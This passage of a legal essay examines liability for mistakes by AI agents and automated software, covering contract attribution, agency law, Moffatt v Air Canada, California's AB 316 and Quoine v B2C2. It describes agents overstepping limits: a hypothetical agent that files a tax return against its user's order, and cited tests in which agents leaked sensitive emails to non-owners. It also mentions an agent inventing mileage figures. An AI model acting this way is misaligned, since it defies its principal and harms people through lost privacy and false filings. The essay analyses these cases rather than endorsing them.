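The United Kingdom itself has not enacted the 1996 law, although Jersey, Guernsey, Bermuda and other territories have laws based on it. The café owner's bid therefore depends on ordinary English contract law, which judges have long applied to contracts made through machines. In *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking* (1971), the Court of Appeal readily found a contract between a motorist and the operator of a car park with an automatic entrance.

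The more useful case for software is *Software Solutions Partners v HMRC* (2007). Software Solutions Partners supplied software that insurance brokers used to deal with insurers. Customs, which then administered VAT, first ruled that the software could assess and accept risks for the insurers. In April 2004 it decided that the company's services weren't exempt from VAT, and in January 2005 it issued an assessment, according to Taxation's *Electronic risk* (2007). Customs wanted up to £1 million, Insurance Times reported in *SSP loses exemption after HM Customs & Excise reverses decision*. The company challenged the decision in the High Court.

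Lawyers now cite the case mainly because the court accepted that the software could make a binding insurance contract without anyone at the insurer considering the application. An English court would probably reach the same result if the café owner's agent submitted a bid and the council's software accepted it.

The case is weaker authority where an AI agent makes a mistake. It concerned a software company's tax, so the court did not have to decide whether an insurer could disown a policy its system should never have issued. The insurers had also chosen to sell policies this way, which made them more like a shop with a vending machine than someone whose agent invents facts.

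### Returns, claims, payments and bids

Most of these texts cover the café owner's bid, but very few cover her tax return. The texts differ mainly in how they define their scope.

The 1996 law applies to commercial activities. Its drafters wanted "commercial" read broadly, and their examples included services, consulting and banking. A bid for a catering contract fits easily, but filing a tax return or claiming a benefit does not, unless a country extends the law when enacting it.

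UETA covers more because its definition of a transaction includes dealings that relate to governmental affairs, as well as business and commercial ones. A state tax return or an unemployment claim can therefore come within section 9, and the record would be attributed to the taxpayer or claimant if it was her act. But UETA applies only if the parties have agreed to deal electronically, and an optional section lets government agencies decide how far they will accept electronic records. Section 14 would add little because it concerns contracts. UETA is also state law, so it doesn't govern a federal tax return.

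E-SIGN defines a "transaction" as relating to business, consumer or commercial affairs, and doesn't include the word "governmental". A bid to supply a federal agency still fits this definition because the agency is buying something. A tax return or benefit claim probably doesn't, because the citizen is reporting to the state or asking it for support.

The 2005 convention applies only to contracts between parties whose places of business are in different countries. The contract can be civil or commercial, so a foreign caterer's contract with a public body could qualify. The café owner's contract wouldn't qualify even if Britain joined the convention. The Automated Contracting law has no cross-border requirement, but it applies only when someone uses a system to form or perform a contract.

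Paying tax is more complicated because it involves two relationships. When the agent tells the café owner's bank to send money to HMRC, it is using her contract with the bank. The Automated Contracting law could attribute that instruction to her, subject to the special rules on payments. Contract rules cannot determine whether the money discharges her tax debt, which is a separate matter between her and HMRC.

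The table applies each text as its drafters wrote it, assuming that it is in force where the agent's user lives.

| Text | Tax return | Benefit claim | Tax payment | Bid for a public contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 model law | No, unless extended | No, unless extended | Instruction to the bank only | Yes |
| UETA | State returns, if the agency accepts them electronically | State claims, on the same condition | Messages to a state agency; other law governs most bank transfers | State and local bids |
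| E-SIGN | Probably not | Probably not | Mostly left to payment and tax law | Yes |
| 2005 convention | No | No | No | International contracts only |
| 2024 model law | No | No | Instruction to the bank only | Yes |

The 2003 tax regulations therefore determine whether the café owner's return is attributed to her. They make an exception for a delivery made without her knowledge or connivance. Article 7 of the Automated Contracting law has no such exception, so under the rules as written, a taxpayer can escape attribution in circumstances where a bidder can't.

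The exception is unlikely to help her. In variants A and C she told the agent to file, so she knew it would deliver a return. She didn't know about the missing £1,000 or the invented mileage, but the regulation appears to concern knowledge of the delivery rather than of each figure. It is also uncertain whether the regulation covers an AI agent, because it refers to a person delivering information on her behalf, and an agent isn't a person. HMRC could answer that if the agent is only her tool, she delivered the return herself and the regulation isn't needed.

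These texts leave a different gap in Variant B, where HMRC's system rejected the return, so there is no completed filing to attribute to anyone. They all start from a message or an action, but the café owner failed to do something the law required. Her duty to file comes from tax law, and so does any excuse for missing the deadline.

Benefit claims also need their own rules, because the 2003 regulations concern tax and the commercial statutes don't cover these claims in Britain. If an agent claims a benefit for someone, the legislation governing that benefit has to determine whether that person has made a valid claim and what happens if the information is wrong.

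UNCITRAL may eventually narrow the gap. A May 2026 note by its secretariat proposes combining UNCITRAL's electronic commerce texts into one, and raises the possibility of applying the 2024 attribution rule outside contracts. The combined text would cover "trade-related services", which may include some non-commercial dealings with government, such as sending import and export documents to customs. If an importer's agent submitted a customs declaration, the importer could then be the declaration's legal author under the same rule that applies to a purchase order.

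The proposal would still not cover an ordinary income tax return or a benefit claim. It would not excuse false information either, because it preserves other laws that require people to disclose information and penalise inaccurate statements. Under the proposal, nobody has to accept electronic messages, so a customs authority could continue to decide whether to let an AI agent file.

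## What if the agent goes beyond its instructions?

Suppose that on 20 January 2028 the café owner tells her agent to prepare her tax return, but not to send it until she has read it. The agent sends it that night. It holds a valid access token, and HMRC's system accepts the return.

In the four variants she had told the agent to go ahead, but here she can say that it disobeyed her. If she had given the same order to a human bookkeeper, agency law would determine how far that excuse protected her. The outcome is less clear with software because, under the leading American statement of agency law, a program cannot be an agent.

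### The rules for a human agent

Agency law deals with a person (the agent) who agrees to act for another (the principal) under the principal's control. The usual American reference is the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of the case law that courts rely on widely, though it isn't a statute. The rules on authority and employment below come from the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006). English law has broadly the same categories.

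An agent has actual authority if he reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants him to act as he does. This can cover details the principal never mentioned. In Riedl and Desai's parcel example, an agent with a $100 limit chooses a $95 courier over the $75 postal service because the post has been unreliable. He has probably stayed within his authority.

Apparent authority depends on what an outsider reasonably believes because of something the principal did. Say the café owner introduces her bookkeeper to a flour merchant as the man who does her buying, but privately tells him never to spend more than £200. He orders £500 of flour. The merchant can hold her to the order, since he had no way of knowing about the limit. She may have a claim against the bookkeeper, who had a duty to follow her lawful instructions. If she sacks the bookkeeper without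 telling the merchant, the bookkeeper may still be able to bind her to new orders.

Ratification is approval after the event. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit explains that a principal who knowingly accepts the benefit of an unauthorised act may be treated as having authorised it. If the bookkeeper buys an oven without permission, and the café owner learns this but uses it for a month, she will probably have to pay for it.

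A different rule applies when an employee injures someone. The employer is liable for wrongs committed within the scope of the job, but not for those committed in "an independent course of conduct" that the employee never meant to serve the employer. Lawyers call this a frolic. The café owner is liable if the bookkeeper knocks down a cyclist on his way to the wholesaler, but probably not if he has taken the van to the seaside for the weekend. The exception doesn't cover dishonesty meant to help the employer, such as inventing a mileage log to reduce the café's tax bill.

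### A program as a tool

Under the Restatement, an agent must be a person, meaning someone who can hold legal rights and owe legal duties. The official commentary therefore rules out animals and inanimate objects (Seng and Tan, 2021, *Artificial Intelligence and Agents*). It gives the example of a man who trains his dog to fetch beer from a shop, to be paid for later. The man owes the money because he bought the beer himself, using the dog, which is not his agent. In another example, a parent lets a child shop online. The child can be the parent's agent, but the computer cannot. Kleinberger (2011), in a textbook on agency, applies the same rule to any computer program, even one that serves as an intermediary.

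If the law treats an AI agent as a tool, the agent can't exceed its authority, because a tool has none. If the café owner presses the wrong key and orders 500 sacks of flour, she can't argue that her keyboard exceeded its authority. Likewise, if she tells her AI agent not to file and it files anyway, her instruction is similar to a setting that failed to work. She can still argue that the other side knew about a mistake, or that a thief was using her token and the act was never hers. But she can't disown the agent's act merely by proving that she had forbidden it.

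The best argument for this view is that outsiders such as a council or merchant see only the agent's message, not the user's instructions, while the user chose the software and can switch it off. Courts reached similar results long before AI. Seng and Tan cite a 1933 American case in which a coin-operated meter sold gas to a customer without any human taking part.

The frolic exception no longer applies either, because it depends on what an employee intended. Some scholars have proposed ways of assigning intentions to AI systems, but the tool view doesn't require them. If the software injures someone, the claim against its user is that she was careless herself.

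### The case for applying agency rules anyway

Samir Chopra and Laurence White made the best-known case for treating software as a legal agent in a 2009 article and a 2011 book. They argued that a program that bids or negotiates makes choices its user might have made differently, and that the concept of authority exists to deal with this kind of discretion. They did not think a program's lack of legal personality prevented it from being an agent. A child can make a contract that binds a parent, even though the same contract would not bind the child.

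Their approach also divides losses according to the type of error:

- In a specification error, the user gives the agent the wrong rule. For example, the café owner types £0.64 as her price. She bears the loss.
- In an induction error, the agent uses its discretion to make a contract that the user objects to. Told to bid a sensible price, it offers lunches at £4.
- In a malfunction error, the rule is right but the software fails to carry it out, as in variant D.

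For induction and malfunction errors, the user or the outsider bears the loss first and can then recover it from the company operating the agent. Chopra and White thought the tool view would make the user bear the losses from all three kinds of error. But their categories are hard to apply to an agent built on a language model, because a rash bid of £4 and a misplaced decimal point can come from the same process of generating text, with nothing broken in either case.

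An essay in Communications of the ACM argues that the purpose of agent status is less to give programs rights than to protect the people who use and deal with them. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit suggests that a user's commands and settings might be evidence of express authority, and that repeatedly letting an agent do a task might imply authority to do it again.

The agency view helps the user most when the other side knows what limits she has set on the software. Suppose the café owner had told the council in writing that her software could not bid below £6 a meal. If it then bid £5.40, agency rules would let her refuse the contract, because the council could not reasonably have believed that the software had authority to bid that low. On the tool view, the bid would be hers, and she would have to rely on the law of mistake. Her letter would be good evidence of a mistake, but it would settle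 the matter less clearly.

### Seng and Tan's objection

Seng and Tan reply that the law can bind users without making software a legal person. The user makes the contract through the program, as the man bought beer through his dog.

Chopra and White cited American cases on a coin-operated locker and a bank's night safe as evidence that courts get into difficulty when a machine can't consent. Seng and Tan argue instead that the locker case was decided on who controlled the contents, and that Pennsylvania's Supreme Court later accepted that a deposit in a night safe could create a contract with the bank.

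Seng and Tan also deny that treating an agent as a tool leaves its user with every loss. Chopra and White's example was an agent on eBay that bids up to a maximum set by the user. Seng and Tan count three programs in that transaction, acting for the seller, the bidder and eBay. Since eBay developed and operates all three, it would bear the risk of a malfunction.

They also find a practical problem with the agency view. An outsider can sue a human agent who said he had authority he lacked, but can't enforce a legal claim against a program. If the user were liable instead, she would be both principal and agent. If the developer were liable, software companies would become their customers' agents, which would be remarkable.

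Seng and Tan described the systems of 2021 as unable to handle a wide variety of tasks, including new ones, and concluded that these systems had no real autonomy. That description no longer fits AI agents well, but the paper's main argument doesn't depend on it. Seng and Tan say that even a conscious program could not be a legal agent until the law made it a person.

*AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, by Cheong, Hua and colleagues, raises a different objection. Agency law assumes that a principal controls the agent, but what an AI agent does depends on the company that trained the model, the company that hosts it and the agent's developer, as well as the user. The user can't see or change most of these influences, and she can't rely on the agent to obey her. The paper describes tests in which agents disclosed 124 emails containing sensitive information after a non-owner presented the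 request as urgent. In another case, an agent recognised that it should consult its owner about an outsider's request concerning files, but carried it out anyway.

In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) would keep agency law as a guide for engineers. They treat its rules as a list of harms to avoid and would prevent many of those harms through software design, including API limits on what an agent can do. Under this approach, withholding permission to file from the café owner's token would work better than telling the agent in a chat not to file.

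In *How to Count AIs* (2026), Arbel, Goldstein and Salib go much further than Chopra and White by proposing an "algorithmic corporation", owned by people and run by AI systems, which could hold property and be sued. They think making only humans liable will not deter agents that act without human review. The corporation would be a legal person and could presumably be an agent in the full sense, but only new legislation could create it.

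As the law stands, Seng and Tan seem right that nobody needs to call the software an agent to hold the user to a contract. Their approach is less satisfactory when the user set a limit and the other side knew about it.

### Can a user escape liability by supervising less?

Agency law could also have a perverse effect when an agent harms someone. Whether a principal is liable for an agent's wrongs depends on how much control she has over the agent's behaviour. The philosopher Matthew Oliver, quoted in *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025), warns that if courts applied this rule to software, operators "could avoid liability by failing to control the AI programs they operate". Under that rule, a café owner who checked everything her agent did would be more likely to be liable than one who never checked.

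Kolt would instead ask who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to put it right. Relevant facts include who saw the safety test results and who could change the agent's design. In the café owner's case, this approach would shift much of the responsibility to the agent's maker.

Under the Restatement, a principal is also liable for harm caused by her own negligence in selecting, training, supervising or otherwise controlling an agent. If a similar rule applied to AI, a user's failure to check what her agent was doing could itself count as negligence. Kolt notes that the Restatement limits this liability to foreseeable harm, and doubts that the limit suits systems as unpredictable as AI agents. A user might escape liability by arguing that nobody could have foreseen what her agent did.

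Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, two law professors whom Kolt cites, argue that using an AI agent instead of a human one should not lower anyone's duty of care. Seng and Tan reach a similar result through the tool view. They would hold users liable if they fail to take reasonable care in selecting, testing, operating and monitoring their software.

All these answers leave courts to decide how much supervision is reasonable. A person who had to check every step would gain little from having an agent, and Kolt points out that people can't easily monitor software that works much faster than they do. For a tax return, a sensible minimum might be for the café owner to read the finished document before anyone declares it correct, without having to follow how the agent put it together.

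### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Air Canada made the best-known attempt to deny responsibility for what a program said. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt used the airline's website to look for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The website's chatbot said that customers who had already travelled could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the date their ticket was issued. Moffatt booked flights in both directions at full price and applied within the 90 days. Air Canada refused the claim. The chatbot had linked to a page stating that the policy did not cover requests made after travel.

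According to *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued, without explaining why, that it could not be liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims, said this amounted to arguing that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity", and called it "a remarkable submission". The tribunal held that the chatbot was just part of Air Canada's website and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another.

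The tribunal found that Air Canada had failed to take reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot. The tribunal awarded him C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

The case has limited weight, though it is often cited to show that companies are responsible for their AI. Hedley (2024), in a message to other legal academics titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, so the tribunal did not need to apply the rules on authority. The case also concerned a large company giving information to a customer on its own website, whereas the café owner is an individual using another company's product to deal with the state. The ruling makes it harder for her to argue that her agent is a separate being, but it does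 not establish that she was careless.

### California's AB 316

The California statute mentioned earlier, Assembly Bill 316 (Civil Code section 1714.46), bans a version of Air Canada's argument. Since 1 January 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used artificial intelligence" that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not assert as a defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The quoted words cover both the café owner and the agent's maker. The statute defines AI to include systems with varying levels of autonomy whose outputs can influence physical or virtual environments, which clearly includes AI agents.

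The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted". A defendant can still raise any other affirmative defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and present evidence that another person or entity was at fault. The Act also does not make anyone automatically liable. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, the plaintiff in a negligence case must still prove a duty of care, a breach of it, causation and damage.

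It is unclear how the Act would treat a user who had forbidden the harmful action. If her whole defence were that the agent disobeyed her, a court would probably treat this as the banned argument reworded. But she could use the same instruction as evidence that she had taken reasonable care or could not have foreseen the harm. The Act would not stop her from blaming the maker for selling an agent that ignores instructions.

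The Act may not cover many dealings with public bodies. In *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), from Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's office, the bill's author referred to AI that had coaxed children into self-harm. A state agency that sued for money lost through an AI agent's claim might count as a plaintiff alleging harm, but a tax penalty imposed without a lawsuit fits the Act's wording less well. The Act doesn't apply in England, so the café owner has to rely on older rules.

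### Does the access token create apparent authority?

The café owner's token is better evidence of authority than most human agents could offer. When she approved the software on HMRC's page, she told HMRC directly what the software was allowed to do. Her later order not to file was private, like the £200 limit on flour. Baker McKenzie expects disputes over AI agents to depend partly on the permissions, credentials and system access that people gave them.

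Her best reply is that the token doesn't show she had approved this return, and that HMRC could hardly assume she had, given its own directions on declarations. The Restatement also provides that if the law requires someone to do an act personally, they haven't performed it if an agent does it for them. So the token probably supports apparent authority to exchange data with HMRC, but gives much weaker support for authority to make her declaration.

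The AI agent isn't a legal person, so this argument works only by analogy. HMRC might avoid this problem by treating the company that makes it as the agent, since a company is a legal person. In the American case *Mobley v. Workday*, a court allowed discrimination claims to go ahead on the theory that a company selling AI screening tools was an agent of the employers who used them. But a firm that sells tax software for people to use themselves usually hasn't agreed to represent them.

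The choice between the tool view and the agency view could decide whether the return counts as hers. Because she had forbidden the agent to file, she has a far better claim to the "knowledge or connivance" exception in the 2003 regulations than in variants A and C. But if the agent is only her tool, the exception may never apply. That would leave her worse off than the client of a disobedient accountant, which is a good reason to read the exception more generously. However, HMRC can't question software as it could an accountant, so it would have to rely on records of what she had told the agent. Kolt notes that developers can design agents to keep detailed records automatically.

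Winning this argument might not help her much, because if the return isn't hers, she hasn't filed one. She could still send her own if she found out before 31 January, but in February she would be late. She might do better to accept the return and correct it.

To stop the software from filing again, she should cancel its access on HMRC's page, which also notifies HMRC. If she just tells the agent to stop, she ends only its actual authority, and HMRC would not know she had done so.

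### Is silence after an acknowledgement ratification?

HMRC sends its success code to the software that filed the return. If the agent doesn't pass the code on, the café owner doesn't know there is anything to object to, so she can't knowingly accept the benefit of the filing. With a human agent, the law often treats what the agent learns on the job as known to the principal. If an AI agent is legally a tool, it would be odd to extend this rule to it, because a tool has no knowledge of its own.

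Her position changes once she knows what the agent has done. Suppose the return also claims the invented mileage from variant C, and she reads it in February, sees that the claim has reduced her bill and pays the lower amount. She has knowingly taken the benefit and would find it hard to disown the return later. A few days' silence while she worked out what had happened would be much weaker evidence that she had accepted it.

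Silence is riskier with the catering bid, because the council may act on the bid. Under the Restatement, a person can be liable if she knows that others believe a transaction is hers and may change their position as a result, but doesn't take reasonable steps to correct them. This applies even if she did nothing to create the belief, as long as the other side justifiably relied on it and lost out as a result. If the café owner had forbidden the agent to bid, but read the council's acceptance and said nothing while it turned other caterers away, she might be liable for the council's loss.

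## Who bears the loss when trading or pricing software makes a mistake?

Under the rules of attribution, the mistaken £0.64 bid in variant D is the café owner's own, so she has to rely mainly on the law of mistake to get out of it. Courts developed that law for human errors, but in the past few decades they have decided similar disputes over insurance, booking, retail and trading software.

Someone who makes a clear offer usually has to keep to it, even if she meant something else, because the other side can see only the offer. The main exception is a unilateral mistake, which is an error by one party that the other knows about. In *Hartog v Colin & Shields*, an English case from 1939, the sellers of some Argentine hare skins quoted a price per pound when they meant a price per piece. The two sides had negotiated by the piece, as was usual in the trade, so the buyer must have noticed the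 mistake. The court refused to enforce the sale.

### Buyers who noticed the wrong price

In January 2003 a man working on a training template accidentally changed the price of a laser printer from S$3,854 to S$66 on the website of Digilandmall, a Singapore online shop. Over almost five days, 784 people ordered 4,086 printers at that price, and the shop's system automatically confirmed the orders. When the shop refused to deliver, six of the buyers sued. They had ordered 1,606 printers between them, according to the case note *Unilateral Mistake at Common Law and in Equity*.

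Their messages from that night damaged their case, which reached the Singapore Court of Appeal as *Chwee Kin Keong and Others v Digilandmall.com Pte Ltd* (2005). A friend told the first buyer that he thought the price was wrong, and the buyer said he wanted as many printers as he could get. Others looked up the normal price, about US$2,000, before ordering. One of them, a lawyer, advised another buyer that a contract made this way was binding. The sixth buyer had told his brother to order some for him, and the court treated the brother's knowledge as the buyer's own.

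The buyers lost because they had known about the error. The court also distinguished actual knowledge from constructive knowledge. Actual knowledge includes deliberately ignoring the obvious, and a court can infer it from the circumstances. It makes the contract void, meaning it never legally existed. Constructive knowledge means that a reasonable person would have realised there was an error, even if the buyer didn't. In Singapore, this makes the contract voidable, meaning a court may set it aside, but only if the buyer also behaved unfairly. The difference matters most to third parties, such as someone who bought one of the printers from the original buyer without knowing about the error. A court can take that person's interests into account if the original contract is voidable, but not if it is void.

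### Quoine v B2C2

Software acted for both sides in the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), so, unlike in *Digilandmall*, nobody looked at the price before ordering.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and used a program to place most of the standing offers to buy and sell on it. The program took its prices from other exchanges. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to make matching changes to the program, which lost its market data and stopped placing new offers to trade bitcoin for ether, another cryptocurrency. The existing offers ran out over the next six days.

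B2C2, a trading firm, used software that calculated its prices from the 20 best orders on the exchange. Its director, Maxime Boonen, had foreseen that there might sometimes be too few orders, so he had added a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoin. By 19 April so few orders were left that the software began offering ether at the fallback price.

Two other customers had borrowed ether from Quoine. The exchange's software constantly checked whether they could afford to repay it, based on what the ether would cost at the prices then on offer. With hardly any offers left, the software wrongly calculated that they were running out of money. As Quoine had designed it to do, it then automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, using up the cheaper offers until it reached B2C2's. In 13 trades, B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for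 309 ether, which was worth about 12 bitcoin at the market rate.

Quoine cancelled the trades the next day and B2C2 sued. Quoine's terms described a completed order as irreversible. A separate notice on its website reserved a right to cancel trades made at an "aberrant value", but the court held that the notice was not part of the contract because Quoine had not drawn users' attention to it well enough. Quoine therefore had to argue that the two customers' mistake made the trades invalid.

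### Whose knowledge counts when software makes the contract?

Four of the five judges rejected this argument. They held that the customers had been mistaken in assuming the exchange would work properly, not about a term of the trades. Both sides' programs had arrived at the price exactly as designed. English law draws the same distinction. In *Statoil v Louis Dreyfus* (2008), a company settled a claim for too little because it had got a date wrong in its calculations. The other side noticed and kept quiet, but the settlement still stood.

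The majority also held that B2C2 had not known of any mistake. Nobody at B2C2 was aware of the trades when the software made them, so the judges had to decide whose knowledge to examine and at what time. They examined the programmer's knowledge, because this kind of program does only what its programmer told it to do. They did not look only at the moment of the trade, because that could have let anyone who traded through software escape the law of mistake.

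The judges therefore examined what Boonen was thinking when he wrote the fallback price. B2C2 would have lost if he had known, or ought to have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept the price, and had set out to exploit this. But Boonen had chosen the number mainly to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. He had reduced it twice, from a very high figure to 50 bitcoin and then to 10. The trial judge called his programming opportunistic but not sinister.

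The majority would also have counted knowledge gained after the software was programmed, if someone at B2C2 had discovered the error before the trades and left the software running to profit from it. Quoine had no evidence of this, only an email that Boonen sent at 6.15 the next morning, headed "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". The majority thought the email came too late to matter, and that Boonen was unlikely to have sent it if he had planned to exploit the error.

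Lord Mance, who dissented, considered the email the most important document in the case. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning what had happened. Any such trader would, like Boonen, have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong. B2C2 would have lost only a windfall if the trades were reversed, and no outsider had yet relied on them. Lord Mance would therefore have let the court set them aside. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords", he wrote. He thought the majority had made relief almost impossible by requiring a programmer to foresee the other side's mistake months in advance.

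The majority reasoned that both sides had chosen to trade without a final chance to check the price, so a court shouldn't give them one afterwards. This is a good argument on an exchange, where a buyer may resell within seconds and undoing one trade can disrupt many others. It is much weaker for a single catering contract that nobody has started to perform.

Quoine lost the case and owed B2C2 compensation. The trial judge would not order Quoine to hand over the bitcoin, because the price had risen so much, and left the amount of damages to be decided later.

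### Knowledge that never reached the computer

Sometimes people in an organisation know the relevant facts, but nobody gives them to the software. Alfred Bockhorst's car insurance in Kansas lapsed in August 1969 because he had not paid. At about 12.45 a.m. on 4 October he was in an accident that killed a pedestrian. Later that morning he posted a cheque to renew the policy and told his insurer's local agent about the accident. The agent forwarded the cheque without mentioning the accident.

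The insurer's claims staff knew within two days what had happened. Its computer, which did not have this information, renewed the policy from 12.01 a.m. on 4 October, about 44 minutes before the accident. The insurer posted the renewal to Bockhorst on 10 October and took more than a month to tell him that he wasn't covered.

In *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Company v. Alfred E. Bockhorst et al* (1972), the US Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit held the insurer to its policy, although the insurer blamed the "inexorable processes" of its computer. Staff had known the facts before the company sent the renewal, and it did not matter that they worked in another department. The court attributed the error to the people who had failed to give the computer the right information.

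Bockhorst knew that his accident came before his payment. But he hid nothing, unlike the printer buyers, who knew that the shop had made a mistake and hoped it wouldn't notice. The court decided the case on waiver (giving up a known right) rather than mistake, but its reasoning about knowledge would also be useful against a council. If a council's catering manager had read the café owner's bid, the council could not easily claim ignorance just because another department's software had accepted it.

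Germany's Federal Court of Justice took another approach in *Flugticketbuchung unter Einsatz elektronischer Kommunikationsmittel* (2012). A man booked flights from Dresden to Larnaca for himself and a companion he had not yet chosen. He typed "noch unbekannt" ("not yet known") as the second passenger's first name and surname, although the booking page warned that names could not be changed later. The airline had no check for such entries because it thought one would cost too much. Its system confirmed a seat for "Mr. Noch unbekannt" and took €365.42 for the two passengers. When the man rang to supply a name, the airline refused it.

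The court held that a message should be interpreted as a human recipient could fairly understand it, not as a computer is likely to process it. A person at the airline would have realised that the customer wanted to choose his companion later. The customer had read the warning, so he could not reasonably take an automatic confirmation as agreement to this. There was therefore no contract for the second seat. The airline had to refund €182.71 but owed the customer no compensation for refusing his companion a seat.

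This result seems fair, because neither side gained from the computer's failure to notice something that any clerk would have seen. It also avoids having to establish the programmer's state of mind. But it works best when the message looks wrong. If a customer mistyped a name and the result was another ordinary name, a human reader would have seen nothing odd.

### The general rule and where it varies

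The party that runs the software generally bears the loss from its mistakes, unless the other side knew about the mistake. In some countries it is enough that the other side should have known. Singapore accepts this only where there was also unfair conduct, while Canadian courts have been more willing to set contracts aside. According to the majority in Quoine, the English cases suggest that English courts have no separate power to grant relief when the other side should have known about the mistake but did not. Article 8 of the UNCITRAL model law, where a country adopts it, would cover unexpected actions by the software that the other side should have recognised.

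German law is more generous to the person who made the mistake. Under its Civil Code, someone who said something she did not mean can often cancel the contract, even if the other side did not know about the mistake. She must act promptly and compensate the other side for what it lost by relying on what she said. This divides the loss more sensibly than an all-or-nothing rule. The café owner would pay for the council's wasted administration, but would not have to cook thousands of lunches for 64p each.

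### Regulators punish weak controls

A firm can also be fined for a software error, whoever bears the private loss. Knight Capital, an American broker, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, traces the loss to a program that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never removed.

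Knight was installing new code on eight servers, and a technician missed one. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on the old program. When customers' orders arrived with that setting, the eighth server started the old program. That program no longer kept count of the shares it had bought or sold, so it went on sending orders after it had filled the customers' requests. It produced more than 4 million trades from 212 small orders. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error, but nobody acted on them.

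The SEC faulted Knight for inadequate risk controls and did not accuse it of meaning to disrupt the market. The SEC's rule requires brokers to have controls "reasonably designed" to manage the risks of trading, such as limits that stop erroneous orders. Knight did not adequately check the orders leaving this system against those that had entered it, and it had no written procedure for a second technician to review new code. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay $12 million without admitting or denying the findings.

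In the Citigroup case, a person made the original mistake and software made it much worse. On 2 May 2022, a trader in London wanted to sell $58 million of shares but typed the amount into the box for the number of units, creating an order for $444 billion. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the trader then saw a pop-up containing 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling. The trader overrode all the warnings that could be overridden. Other controls blocked $255 billion of the order, but the remaining $189 billion went to a trading algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion of shares across Europe before the trader cancelled the order 14 minutes after placing it.

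Citigroup lost $48 million on the trades. The Prudential Regulation Authority fined it £33,880,000 (*Final Notice*, 2024), and the FCA fined it £27,766,200 for lack of care and poor controls. For example, the London desk had no absolute limit on the total size of such an order, although the New York desk had had one since 2013.

These penalties did not require intent, but a firm with sensible controls could suffer a freak failure without breaking the rules. The rules apply to financial firms, not cafés, but Citigroup's pop-up is a useful warning for anyone designing an AI agent. Asking the user to approve a bid protects her very little if the price is buried among hundreds of other messages. A fixed minimum bid of £5 a lunch would have stopped the error in variant D.

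### What changes with a learned model?

The majority in Quoine limited its reasoning to deterministic programs, which always produce the same output from the same input. The trial judge had suggested that the law would need to develop for artificial intelligence that could be said to have "a mind of its own". *Resolving Wrongs in Algorithmic Contracting* (Cheong and Zou, 2025) argues that the majority sidestepped this harder problem.

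*Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* describes a deterministic program as one that applies rules written in advance to reach conclusions set in advance. Whether the conclusions were set in advance probably matters more than whether they are repeatable, because an engineer can make some language models give the same answer to the same question every time without anyone having chosen that answer. Boonen chose the number 10 himself and could explain why in court, whereas nobody chose £0.64.

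In variant D, however, it is the council's knowledge that matters, because the café owner made the mistake. The problem in Quoine therefore arises only if the council also leaves the decision to software. Suppose it uses an AI agent to compare bids and accept the best one. The model developer's engineers never thought about catering, the agent's maker wrote general instructions for comparing bids, and a council officer asked for the best value. A court that looked for a programmer who had foreseen the café owner's mistake would find nobody, and the council would keep the favourable contract.

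Part of the majority's approach would still work, because it also counts what the person running the software learns before the contract is made. An officer who saw the 64p bid and let the agent accept it could not use the agent as an excuse. But this gives councils a reason not to look at bids before their agents accept them.

Cheong and Zou describe several alternatives. Harsimar Dhanoa compares the programmer to a lawyer acting for a client, and would focus on what the client knew, especially where the client chose a commonly available tool. Vincent Ooi would make the party using the software bear the risk of its failure, unless it would be unreasonable for the other side to exploit an obvious mistake. Ooi's approach suits AI agents better, because a court can judge whether a mistake was obvious without finding anyone who had thought about it in advance. Lord Mance's test has the same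 advantage.

Cheong and Zou prefer to adapt the law on unconscionable conduct, meaning seriously unfair behaviour. Australian consumer law can apply to a whole system of conduct, and American courts can weigh unfairness in how a contract was made together with unfairness in its terms. An adapted law would help against a company that designed its agent to trap other people's agents, but it would help the café owner less, because the council did nothing unfair until it insisted on the price.

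An AI agent may also leave evidence that older software did not. If the council's agent wrote in its log that the 64p bid was probably a typing error and then accepted it, a court would have to decide whether the council knew of the error. In the printer case, the court treated the sixth buyer as knowing what his brother knew, but the brother was a person, and a tool has no knowledge to pass on. The café owner's better argument would be that the council had the log and could easily have read it. The court in Bockhorst's case accepted a similar argument, treating a company as knowing what it would have learned from a simple inquiry. An English court might instead require proof that somebody deliberately avoided looking.

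### Must the café owner supply lunches at 64p?

She probably doesn't have to, if a council officer looked at the bids. Her mistake was about the price, which is a term of the contract, so she doesn't have the problem that lost Quoine its case. The other bids are strong evidence of what the council knew, since the next lowest was £5.90. In the Canadian case *McMaster University v Wilchar Construction* (1971), a builder accidentally left out a clause on rising wages that all the other bidders had included. The court found that the university had known of the mistake when it accepted the bid.

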